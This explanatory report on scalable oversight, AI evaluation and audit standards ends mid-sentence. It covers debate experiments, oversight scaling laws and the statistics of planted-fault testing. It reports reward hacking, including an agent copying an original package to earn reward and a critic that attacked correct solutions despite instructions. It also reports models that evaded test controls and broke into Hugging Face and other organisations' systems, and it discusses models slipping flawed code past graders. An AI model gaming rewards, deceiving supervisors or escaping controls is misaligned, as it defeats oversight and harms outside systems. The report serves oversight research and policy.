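# Independent evaluation standards and auditable supervision requirements for advanced AI

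## Supervision, evaluation and audit: the basic ideas

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier developers, shape a model's behaviour by training it, watching what it does and correcting it, rather than by programming it line by line. Supervision is all of this judging and correcting, by people or by other models, during training and after release. Most of it happens out of public sight, so customers, insurers and regulators have largely had to rely on the developer's own account of how well it works. A small field of outside evaluators and auditors is now trying to give them better grounds for trust.

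### How a model learns from feedback

To train a language model, an algorithm first feeds it an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next word well. The model then learns from feedback. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict which answer a person would prefer, and it scores new answers that people haven't judged. The algorithm then shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

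Developers have since automated more of the judging. In Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, a model gives feedback based on written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the method as evidence that such principles can partly replace continuous human judgment. When work has a checkable result, as software often does, a program can also run tests.

Suppose a developer trains a model to fix software bugs. The model receives a bug report and a copy of the program, and writes a change to the code. Automated tests run the changed program, and a second model, the grader, reads the change and rates whether it is sound and safe. The score combines the test results with the grader's rating, and a few engineers review a small sample of the ratings. The supervision includes the tests, the grader, the engineers and any monitoring of the model once customers use it.

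Training of this kind strengthens whatever earns a high score, which may differ from what the developer wanted. The model might repair the fault, but it might instead work out what the tests expect and return that without repairing anything, or add a comment that reassures the grader. Researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), traces it to the gap between the proxy a developer can measure and the goal behind it, and cites work by Gao and colleagues on the tendency of more capable agents to exploit a faulty reward further. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case close to this example, in which an agent asked to recreate a software package found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI is now expanding the use of graders that look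 at how a model completed a task as well as whether it did.

### Work that people cannot judge

Engineers might catch such tricks if they read every change. Human supervision does not extend to every change, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons, which call for different remedies. An agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or it may work outside the reviewer's expertise.

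When there are too many code changes to review, a developer can check a random sample. If 1% of the changes contain a serious flaw and engineers read 200 of them, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one flaw, assuming they recognise every flaw they see. If they recognise only one flaw in ten, the chance falls to 18%, and they would have to read 2,000 changes to bring it back to 87%. If they cannot recognise the flaws at all, no sample is large enough. Adding reviewers therefore solves the problem of volume but does little when flaws are hard to recognise.

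A model can also make the second problem worse. Ji and colleagues note that a model trained on human feedback may produce answers that its judges find hard to understand, which makes their feedback less valuable. This can happen without the model planning it. If obscure code gets past reviewers more often than clear code with the same flaw, training will favour obscure code.

The term scalable oversight has been used for both problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were mainly concerned with volume, and wrote of using limited amounts of human oversight effectively. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were writing about the difficulty of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The term now usually covers methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or machine,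 reliably judge the work of a more capable AI. The capability gap is how much more able the supervised model is than its supervisor at the task in question.

Several such methods have been proposed and tested in experiments. In debate, one model would argue that a code change is safe and another that it is not, and the engineer would judge the arguments instead of reviewing all the code. Recursive reward modelling stacks graders so that each supervises the one below, with human judgement at the top. Process reward models score the steps of a solution as well as its final result, which works best where a grader can check each step separately. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that open-ended work by agents often lacks such steps, and says it is too early to rank the three methods for agents in commercial use.

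*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, reports no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether they work at all for research tasks without clear answers. So an outsider examining a developer's supervision today would probably find simpler methods: test suites, model graders, monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and people who check some of the output.

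### The model, the developer and the supervision

That outsider could check whether the code-writing model is fit to use by examining its behaviour, the company that made it, or the process used to judge and correct it. A good finding about one of these is only weak evidence about the others.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give the finished model two hundred faulty programs, some of them impossible to fix, and count how often it fixes the fault, how often it reports that it can't and how often it fakes a fix. The test gives a concrete result and other people can repeat it, but the result applies mainly to the conditions tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make sure such results mean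 much outside the specific settings of the test.

In an audit, an outside party examines the developer, using non-public information to check its claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. The auditor may check whether the developer ran the tests it reported, who had the power to stop the release and whether that person saw the results, and whether the company uses a stronger version internally with fewer safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a model alone invites an "abstraction error", in which an assessor examines one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model that never reaches a customer can also cause harm. Most of the activity in OpenAI's incident came from a research model for internal use only, which no evaluation of OpenAI's public products would have covered.

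The supervision process needs its own evaluation. An assessor could plant known flaws in code changes and count how many the grader accepts. Independent engineers could rate the same changes as the grader without seeing its ratings. The assessor could also check records for how many changes no person read and what happened each time a monitor raised an alarm. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how the developer did its own checks and whether its conclusions hold up, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. Reading the grader's past ratings would be part of a confirmatory assessment, while planting new flaws would be part of a robustness assessment.

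A model can score well on an evaluation even if its supervision was weak. If the grader misses one class of security flaw, the model can learn to write code with that flaw, and an evaluation that relies on the same grader will miss it too. Supervision can also be weak despite a good plan. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors reading its models' reasoning on many training runs, but not on the evaluations where the trouble occurred. An auditor who asked only whether the company had monitors would have been told, truthfully, that it did, and could have missed this gap.

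Writers use these terms differently. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to organisations as well as models, use "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, and use "assessment" for any activity that involves either. The narrower sense of "evaluation", a test on a model, is useful because it distinguishes an evaluation from an audit.

### Who checks whom

Other industries settled most of the remaining terms long ago. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a common vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), that applies to products, services, processes and organisations.

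ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process for obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating that information objectively, to determine how far the thing meets the requirements. A regulation, a standard or a technical specification can state these requirements. For the purposes of an audit, a standard is a document that sets out what the developer must do or achieve. The requirements have to exist before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor does not know what information to collect. An auditor of the code-writing model could measure whether the grader stays within a stated limit on the share of planted flaws it may accept, but could do little with a requirement that "the grader should be reliable".

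Certification follows the examination and is a third party's statement that the developer, model or process has met the requirements. An audit does not always lead to certification, since it may find that the developer fell short, and a certificate is not by itself a legal guarantee. Accreditation applies to the auditor or certifier, and formally demonstrates that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. A developer may hold a certificate from an unaccredited body.

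ISO/IEC also defines what makes a check independent. A developer's check on itself is a first-party activity, even if the developer brings in an outside consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. A bank that tests the code-writing model before buying it acts as a second party, because it has an interest as a user. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Whether an assessor has an office inside the company or operates under a separate name therefore does not settle whether it is independent.

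Put together, the roles form a chain:

| Role | What it does | In the code-writing example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | Writes the requirements for developers, and often for auditors too | Limits the share of planted flaws that the grader may accept |
| Accreditor | Examines auditors | Checks that the auditor's staff can interpret training records and have no stake in the developer |
| Auditor | Examines the developer against the standard and reports | Plants flaws, reads records, interviews engineers |
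| Developer | Supervises the model and opens its records to the auditor | Runs the tests and the grader, and corrects what they miss |
| Public | Reads the published conclusion and decides how far to rely on it | Buys, insures, regulates or avoids the model |

A government can have more than one of these roles, or none. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditor's authority may come from the state, from contracts or from acceptance in the market.

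The public sees the least of anyone involved. Publishing everything would give it more direct access, but developers have some fair reasons to refuse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues add that much of the material needs expert interpretation. They also see a structural conflict of interest in self-assessment, since the company judging whether a model is safe enough to release is also racing to release it. The auditor's job is to examine the unpublished material and publish a conclusion the public can use. How much confidence that conclusion deserves depends partly on what the auditor could examine, and Brundage and colleagues propose expressing this confidence as a grade, or assurance level. It also depends on the conclusion's age, because developers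 constantly change their models and the software around them, and a finding that was accurate when made may mislead within weeks.

These questions became urgent in 2026. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then searched its own test records and found three cases of models entering real organisations' systems. By late September, the two companies and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Developers responded by promising to use outside assessors, and six companies signed a White House accord that included such a promise,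 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December, Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) still described the pledges as voluntary. Illinois, however, enacted a law in July that will make independent audits compulsory for large developers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

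Developers are thus appointing auditors, but the roles above them in the chain, such as setting standards and accrediting auditors, remain largely unfilled. Evaluators told NPR in September that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports must include. Several organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that covers the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced that assessors from a consulting firm would work inside the company, acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such assessors should see or how they should report it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still proposing that the field create an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the accountants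 of listed American companies. Fathom, a nonprofit, has pushed for legislation on "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check developers' work.

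## What scalable oversight experiments measure

A standard that limits the share of planted flaws a grader may accept needs experiments to set a sensible limit. When a model in these experiments is more capable than its supervisor, researchers cannot tell from the supervisor's verdict alone whether it is correct. They therefore choose tasks whose answers someone else knows, withhold those answers from the supervisor, and mark the supervisor's work afterwards.

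### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed the sandwiching design in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first trial. The name refers to the model's place between experts, who can do the task well, and non-experts, who have to get good answers out of the model without the experts' help. The model contains more relevant knowledge than an ordinary person has, but its answers don't reliably reflect that knowledge.

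In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on a great deal of research, some of it debunked. Once these people are satisfied with the advice, clinicians grade it. The researchers then change the method and try again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to grade the work of a model that outperforms every expert.

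Bowman and colleagues simplified this design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts. One group answered 100 exam questions on specialised subjects. Another answered 100 questions about short stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group for doing better unaided than the model did. The exclusions fit the design, which tests whether people can supervise a model that is more capable than they are, but they reduced the sample to eight people.

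### Debate and its first tests

Chatting with a model is the simplest way to supervise it. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. Two models receive a question with two possible answers, and each must defend one. Both write an opening argument without seeing the other's, then read their opponent's argument and reply. After a fixed number of rounds, a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who could not have found the flaw can recognise it once the opponent points it out.

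Experimenters usually compare debate with two alternatives. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the model. In the other, the judge answers alone. A method adds nothing if the judge does no better with it than alone, even if it outperforms consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, created a gap between judge and debaters by hiding information. The debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judges could not. A tool marked quotations that really came from the story, so that judges knew which evidence to trust. The judges scored as follows:

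| Method | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The debate result is encouraging for anyone who wants to train models this way, because training would push them to be more persuasive.

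Hidden information is an unusual kind of gap. An engineer reviewing a model's code can open the file but may still not understand it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that without verified quotations a dishonest debater could have made up a different story.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and models of varying strength as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but did much less well against the judge's unaided answers. When the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, debate helped most judges, but giving the judge the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, one of the two judges in the most relevant range of ability gained a little from debate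 and the other showed no significant change. The weakest judge and a judge as strong as the debaters both did better alone.

The same study let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a model would behave in training. Judges were about as convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. With an opponent present, they rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more right ones.

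### Newer results with people and models as judges

By 2026, researchers could run debates between far stronger models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They arranged for about half the judges to start from a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition but did not improve with consultancy.

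The paper's title makes a stronger claim than the results support. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct judges out of 92. With 92 judges, the usual margin of error around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Debate moved people towards the truth but did not make them dependable supervisors. Pooling votes weighted by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Using only the most confident judgements raised it to 75% but kept only 28% of them, so someone would still have to deal with the other 72%.

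Results for model judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79% (not a statistically significant change), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72% to 48%. Discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44% when three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, but raised it from 58% to 64% among seven judges drawn from different models. A developer that runs its grader several times and takes the agreed answer may therefore get less protection than the number of runs suggests.

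*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic can agree or disagree. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken.

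Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, cutting that error by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is the more harmful error in training because it rewards the model for flawed work. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Before a developer relies on such a system, Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what it is told. An auditor could run both tests on the code-writing model's grader. However, the rule behind these tests is based on five pairings and on tasks that a program can mark.

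The best method may also change with the size of the gap. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average and lowered that of two stronger groups of judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. A method's score therefore means little unless the judge and the supervised model are named.

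### Debate as a training method

In the experiments so far, the judge graded the work of finished models. During training the model adapts to the judge, so an initially accurate judge may not stay accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, using a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. In the debate version, a copy of the trained model first criticised the solution, and its reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

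Without a critic, rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse, which is the mark of reward hacking. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy on fresh problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or 45%. Accuracy with the critic also held up as training continued. This matters more than the small gain at the peak because, on work without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy has peaked and so does not know when to stop training.

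The result depended on a lot of adjustment. Without a limit on the length of critiques, the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the researchers think models will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. In one version, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned from the reward to attack them anyway. An auditor who read only the critic's instructions would have misunderstood what it did.

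Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and found that accuracy rose but exploitation of the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems in the Wells experiment, which the model had nearly mastered before training began. Both experiments used mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. It is still unknown whether debate would protect a judge of research plans or security advice. This matters for proposals to use debate training as the basis for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

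### How success changes with the gap

Each experiment above measures supervision at one gap, or a few. A developer planning to supervise its next model needs to know what happens as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find out by treating supervision as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees. They gave each player an Elo rating, the system that chess uses to predict results from past games. If the overseer's rating is G and the other player's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

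p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give an even chance. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or 9.1%.

Every model has two ratings in each game, one for each role, which the researchers worked out from the results of matches between all the models. They then related these ratings to general capability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their formula has three parts. Below some level of general capability, g₁, a model cannot play the game properly and its rating stays at a floor. Above a higher level, g₂, it has nothing left to learn and its rating stays at a ceiling. Between the two, the rating rises in a straight line:

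rating = floor + α × (g − g₁)

Here g is general capability and α is the number of rating points that each extra point of capability brings. The researchers first checked this shape on a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy. They then fitted ratings for up to 14 models in four games that resemble supervision:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
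|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater defending the truth | Judges improve, debaters stay about level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Both sides improve, the code's author faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improve, the AI stays about level | 9.4% |

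The last column assumes nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises one slightly stronger than itself. If that succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and supervises a third, and so on up to the target. Each step is easier than supervising the target directly, but every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. The percentages in the table use whatever number of steps gives the best result.

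A hand calculation shows when nesting helps. Suppose the target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general capability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. In an even game, where equally capable players have equal ratings, a single step has the 9.1% chance of success given above. With two steps of 200 points, each has a chance of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 24%, and both succeed only 5.8% of the time, so nesting lowers the chance of success.

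If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning the single leap. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step and has a 76% chance of winning it, so both steps succeed 57.7% of the time.

| Number of steps | Even game | Game favouring the overseer by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
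| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

In this example, nesting can increase the overseer's advantage only if the overseer already has one. Even in the favourable game, a third step makes the result worse, because the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of a smaller gap. When the two sides' ratings rise at different rates, as they do in the four games, the best number of steps also depends on those rates.

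Debate's 51.7% is not directly comparable with the other three headline percentages, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas a player acting at random would almost never win the other games. Engels and colleagues calculated the results for nested chains from single games instead of running the chains, assuming that one step's outcome does not affect the next. The models they used scored between 1,103 and 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points, so any estimate for a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines beyond the models tested. The models were also following instructions to deceive, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

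The comparison between games may hold up better than the exact percentages. Supervision is easier to sustain when extra capability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen. In these tests, that was true of debate but not of checking code for hidden behaviour. This suggests that the developer of the code-writing model should measure its reviewers again with each new generation, since they may fall behind even if they are improving.

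### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

When a task is too large to judge all at once, such as a long program, debaters can break the main claim into smaller ones. The critic disputes one part, the debaters break that part down further, and eventually a person judges one small point. This works only if the critic can locate the flaw, and a short debate about a story may not reveal that weakness.

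Researchers who tried debate with human debaters and judges found that it often fails. According to *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of a 2020 post by Barnes, a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. This became known as the obfuscated-arguments problem, and the researchers had no fix for it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates obfuscation in debate with prime numbers. In its example, a dishonest debater claims that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. A quick test shows that the claim is false, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater splits the claim into parts, each stating that a particular range of numbers contains no factor. Both debaters know that one part is false, but neither can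 say which, so the other debater will probably challenge the wrong range and lose.

In the new version, a prover splits the claim into parts. An estimator replaces the critic and estimates how likely each part is to be true, instead of picking the false one. The prover then chooses a part and labels its estimate too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen part until a person can judge what remains. At each level, the prover gains and the estimator loses in proportion to any error the prover correctly identified.

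If one part in ten is false and nobody knows which, the estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a true part, the estimate is off by only a tenth, and if the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about a hundredth. Because the estimator can express uncertainty, the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can always secure a certain minimum average reward in this game, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that can hold the average reward down to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, without needing vastly more computation than the prover. If training reaches the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do noticeably better, the prover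 answers almost every question correctly. A developer could then judge from the prover's average reward whether training had worked.

The guarantee holds only under several assumptions:

- The prover can correctly answer every smaller question that its argument raises.
- The person at the end judges the last small point correctly.
- Each claim splits into only a few parts, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number.
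- The argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion.

An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of those would have to be overturned to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all twenty of its supporting claims, a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 20% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 20. Claims that a program is secure tend to be of this second kind, because one bad function can make the whole program insecure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover could supply overlapping tests, so that the argument does not depend on any single one.

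The method rejects any argument that is not stable, even if it is true. The guarantee could also require a lot of work from the estimator. The honest prover's assured reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. The estimator has to be precise enough to detect a difference that small, and in the proof its work grows with the square of that precision, here by a factor of more than 16 million. This is a worst-case bound, and real debates might need far less, but the theorem does not show that they would. The July 2026 version also corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.

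### Use outside the laboratory

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented production use as of October 2026. The closest documented example is probably Google DeepMind's debate training, which used a capable model and the company's own training algorithm but was limited to mathematics. One obstacle may be that debate training took more steps to reach its peak than ordinary training and made the software more complicated. A single critique before the grader's decision would require fewer resources, and Elasky and colleagues' results suggest it could capture most of the benefit.

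Developers have been quicker to adopt AI control, a different family of methods designed to limit the harm done by a model that may be working against its supervisors. *Comprehension Audits* reports that these methods are now being applied to agents as they run. They can contain a bad action even if no one has correctly judged the quality of the model's work, so their use is little evidence of whether scalable oversight works.

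A developer could also have added a critic to its training process without announcing it. Published papers cannot rule that out, but an auditor with access to the training set-up could check.

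## Turning an oversight result into a requirement

An auditor who finds a critic in a developer's training set-up cannot pass or fail the developer until a rule states what the developer had to do. A regulator writing that rule could require a method that did well in experiments on scalable oversight, require a result and let the developer choose the method, or require the developer to make its own argument that the model is safe enough.

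### Three ways to write the rule

A process rule prescribes what the developer does. For the code-writing model it might read:

> A critic model shall examine every code change before the grader scores it. Each week, two engineers who had no part in training the model shall each review 200 randomly chosen changes.

An auditor can check most of this from logs and staff lists, and the developer knows in advance whether it complies. EU law already contains a staffing rule of this kind. Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, an organisation that uses a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

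A developer can obey such a clause without catching anything, because two engineers who cannot recognise a flaw still satisfy it. The critic may not help either. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, it helped in only three of five pairings of model and judge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns of a real risk that oversight turns into formal compliance with little control behind it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens when a badly designed scheme makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real power to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

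A performance rule sets a result and lets the developer find its own way there:

> Before release, the developer shall show with 95% confidence that its supervision approves fewer than 1% of the code changes in which an independent assessor has planted a fault. It shall also show that its supervision rejects no more than 10% of sound changes.

The second sentence is there because a grader that rejected everything would satisfy the first. Real methods also tend toward rejection. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debate led the judges to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

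Regulators of other dangerous technologies use numbers like these. Engels and colleagues cite US limits of fewer than 10⁻⁵ fatalities per hour for aircraft and less than 10⁻⁴ core-damage events per year for nuclear reactors. Engineers can't watch a reactor for 10,000 years, so they estimate its core-damage rate by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. But the failure rates of a supervision system's parts aren't known, so its miss rate has to come from direct trials, which cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of planting. In published results, judges working on hard questions often erred in a tenth of cases or more, so a regulator who adopted a 1% limit today would have to restrict it to faults that are fairly easy to recognise.

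With the third form of rule, the developer has to produce a safety case:

> Before release, the developer shall give the regulator a written argument, with supporting evidence, that faults missed by supervision will not cause serious harm in the stated use. The developer shall state in the argument which findings would invalidate it, and shall suspend that use if any of them occurs.

This duty can cover matters that the other two clauses leave out, such as where the code will run and how much damage one missed fault could do there. It also allows methods that nobody has invented yet. However, it shifts the difficulty to whoever has to judge the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much work this judgment takes. The safety case aimed to show that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to work secretly against its developer.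 The reviewers first studied the method of writing safety cases, then each read the case alone and listed concerns. Together they examined its scope, the decision it was meant to support and the validity of its logic, and built their own representation of the system. They weighed the evidence and searched for counterclaims only after these steps.

A regulator without such a team might approve a document because it is well written. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. AI can now write coherent documents that no person involved understands, so a good safety case is weaker evidence of that understanding.

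The same researchers tried out a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write its product code. They dropped an inherited assumption that oversight of the code would work and used a stated detection rate instead. Measured performance can thus serve as evidence in a safety case, and a regulator who wants an argument about harm can still require a number for how well supervision works wherever the argument depends on it.

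### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose the supervision of the code-writing model misses a share f of planted faults. It catches any one fault with probability 1 − f. If the trials are independent, it catches all n of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one miss is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a true miss rate of 1%, a test of 100 faults would expose at least one miss only 63% of the time. A developer whose supervision only just breaks the rule would have a 37% chance of a perfect score. To support a claim with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system at the limit would reveal itself 95% of the time:

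1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The assessor therefore needs 299 trials without a miss. Dividing three by the miss rate f approximates the required number of trials, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Here, "95% confidence" means that supervision with a miss rate of 1% or more would produce a clean run of this length less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the miss rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%.

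Good supervision systems can often fail this test. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, gets through 299 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. One with a miss rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. A regulator could make the test fairer by requiring more trials and permitting a few misses. Passing 473 trials with at most one miss, or 628 with at most two, supports the same claim at the same confidence. The regulator has to fix the number of trials and permitted misses in advance, because if an assessor can keep adding trials until the system passes, the result no longer supports the claim with 95% confidence.

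A developer can pass by chance if it repeats the test enough times. Supervision with a miss rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a developer that took the test fourteen times, with fresh faults each time, would have a better than even chance of passing at least once. If the developer reports only the pass, the regulator can't tell it from a pass on the first attempt. The clause should therefore require the developer to report every attempt.

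The 299 trials also have to differ from one another, because planting the same fault in 299 programs mostly repeats one test. But mixing many kinds of fault leaves fewer trials of each kind. If the assessor plants ten kinds, thirty of each, and the supervision catches all 300, the overall miss rate for that mixture is probably below 1%. For any single kind, the thirty trials only rule out a miss rate above about 9.5%. A rule that sets the limit at 1% for each of the ten kinds needs 2,990 trials, 299 of each.

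An average over a mixture of faults describes an honest model reasonably well, because such a model makes all sorts of mistakes, but a model trying to get bad code approved would favour the faults that the grader handles worst. An assessor who suspects this should report the result for the worst category beside the average, and should let a capable model, instructed to deceive, choose some of the faults. Even then, the result may not cover faults that a different attacker would find.

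### When the result expires

The calculation assumes that the next code change is made under the same conditions as the 299 in the test, with roughly the same supervised model, supervisor and tasks. These conditions rarely stay the same at a frontier developer.

A developer can break the rule without changing its supervision, because the overseer's failure rate can rise as the model improves. The rating formula that Engels and colleagues use gives an idea of how fast. On their scale, an overseer that fails 1% of the time has a rating about 798 points above its opponent's in that game. If a new version of the model gains 100 points at slipping faults past the reviewer, and the reviewer does not improve, the failure rate rises to 1.8%. It rises to 3.1% after a gain of 200 points and to 9.2% after 400.

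The spread of success rates across the four oversight games suggests that a change of task can do as much damage. A pass on bug fixes would therefore be little evidence that the same grader is reliable when the model starts to design login systems.

A rule can deal with this by giving each result an expiry date and a list of events that end it early:

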